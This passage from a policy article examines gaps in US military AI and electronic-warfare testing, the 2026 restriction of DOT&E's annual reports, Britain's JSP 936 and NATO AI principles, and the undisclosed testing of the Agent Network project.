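| More jammers, of more types, against radar, GPS and data links | Test ranges cannot imitate the dense, crowded signals of a modern battlefield |
| Mobile instruments that record radio signals | Without them, testers may not know which signals were present when a system failed |
| Realistic simulated ranges for autonomous systems | Developers could run real hardware and software against them |
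| Specialists in software integration and data analysis | Testers need them to measure the performance and risk of AI systems |

The second row matters even when a test includes plenty of jamming. If boat 4's reports stop at 10.15 and nobody recorded the signals, the tester can't tell whether the cause was the jammer, interference from another boat or a broken radio.

Simulation could replace some live jamming, but validated threat models are scarce. DOT&E reported that recent electronic warfare programmes for ships had only two threat models validated by the intelligence agencies, and that adversaries were developing weapons faster than the department could develop validated models of them. DOT&E also planned to study gaps in expertise across the department's test workforce after the recent cuts.

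In its annual report, DOT&E also promised to work with other offices to "reexamine and overhaul" test policies and manuals. The revised rules could cover generative AI, but DOT&E presented the overhaul mainly as a way to support faster buying and avoid duplicate tests.

### Closing the reports to the public

On 30 July 2026, DOT&E's director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of the office's unclassified annual reports. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), readers now need a military-standard identity card. The department argued that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts from the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses.

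That risk is real, because a sentence about one radio's range and another about a drone's navigation may each be harmless but together could help somebody choose a jammer. The restriction will affect future reports more than old ones, which it does little to protect because anyone could have saved a copy during those 25 years. The watchdog group POGO found that on 17 August the files still opened for people who knew their addresses, and it has published its own archive.

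POGO argues that the restriction appears to break laws that require the office to produce an unclassified annual report without limits on its distribution, and the department to post such reports on a public website. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, demanded an explanation. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) quotes them as writing that the reports help ensure that the department fixes critical deficiencies. Warren also pointed out that Henninger had promised at her nomination hearing to keep the public informed "to the maximum extent possible".

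The public could lose information like that in the report published in March, which lists missing jammers and threat models. That list helps outsiders judge how realistic a test under jamming could have been, even when the department publishes no results from the test.

### Britain and NATO

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its own rules, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. They cover AI from design to disposal, whereas the American manual concentrates on operational and live-fire tests. British publications of this kind separate directives, which staff must follow, from guidance on how to comply. The first part of JSP 936 is a directive, so it is closer in force to the American manual than to the guidebooks.

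JSP 936 puts more emphasis on who answers for the risks, and requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. The American manual is more specific about the data testers must withhold and the attacks they must try. The two approaches complement each other, because the responsible officers need test data to judge the risk, and bad test results may achieve nothing unless someone has to act on them.

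In 2021, NATO allies agreed on principles for using AI responsibly. Under the principle of reliability, each application should have a well-defined use, and testing should cover its safety, security and robustness for that use throughout its life. In 2024, the allies also agreed to work towards an alliance-wide system for testing AI.

These are political commitments rather than test procedures, and each ally can rely on its own national methods. Two allies could bring vessel-ranking aids to the same exercise and both describe them as reliable, even though one tested its aid against false positions and the other used only good data. An officer who receives conflicting recommendations from the two aids would need to know this before deciding which to trust.

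### Agent Network

Agent Network is one of seven projects that the Department of War (2026) set up in its AI strategy in January. When the department launched the project in June, it promised testing, evaluation and oversight throughout development and fielding. As of early October 2026, the department does not appear to have published a test plan, pass marks or results.

If the agents run on large language models, as many AI agents do, the testing manual does not apply to them. The weapons directive probably doesn't apply either, as long as Agent Network only presents options to commanders. The department may well be testing Agent Network thoroughly under other rules, but outsiders can't tell which ones. They also can't easily find out whether DOT&E oversees the project, because opening the office's link to its current oversight list now requires the same identity card as reading its annual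 reports.

Even "testing" could mean several things here. Richard and colleagues distinguish the AI model, the agent built around it, and the complete system of agents and officers. A company could test its model on thousands of questions without learning whether the agent consults an outdated database. If the department then tested only the agent, it still wouldn't know whether tired officers approve whatever the agent suggests.

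Tests of the model alone may also be less dependable than they seem. Richard and colleagues point out that in July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed failures in their own evaluation programmes, and that agents have the limits of the models they use. The incidents concerned hacking rather than military advice, but a department that relied on a supplier's tests would depend on similar programmes.

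The department has good reason not to publish Agent Network's weaknesses, but it could describe how it tests the project without revealing how well the agents did. For example, it could state whether the tests include officers, whether some data sources stop reporting or report false data, and whether the testers are independent of the agents' developers.
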